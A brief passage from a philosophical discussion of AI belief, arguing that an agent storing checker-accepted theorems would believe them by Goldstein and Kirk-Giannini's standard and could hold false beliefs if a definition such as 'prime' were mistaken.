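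An agent could combine the two by saving each theorem that the checker accepted, building later proofs on it, and deleting it if someone found a mistake in the definitions. By Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's standard, it would believe the theorems in its file. It would adopt each belief because the checker had accepted the proof, so an error like the one about "prime" could give it a false belief even if the formal proof was valid.
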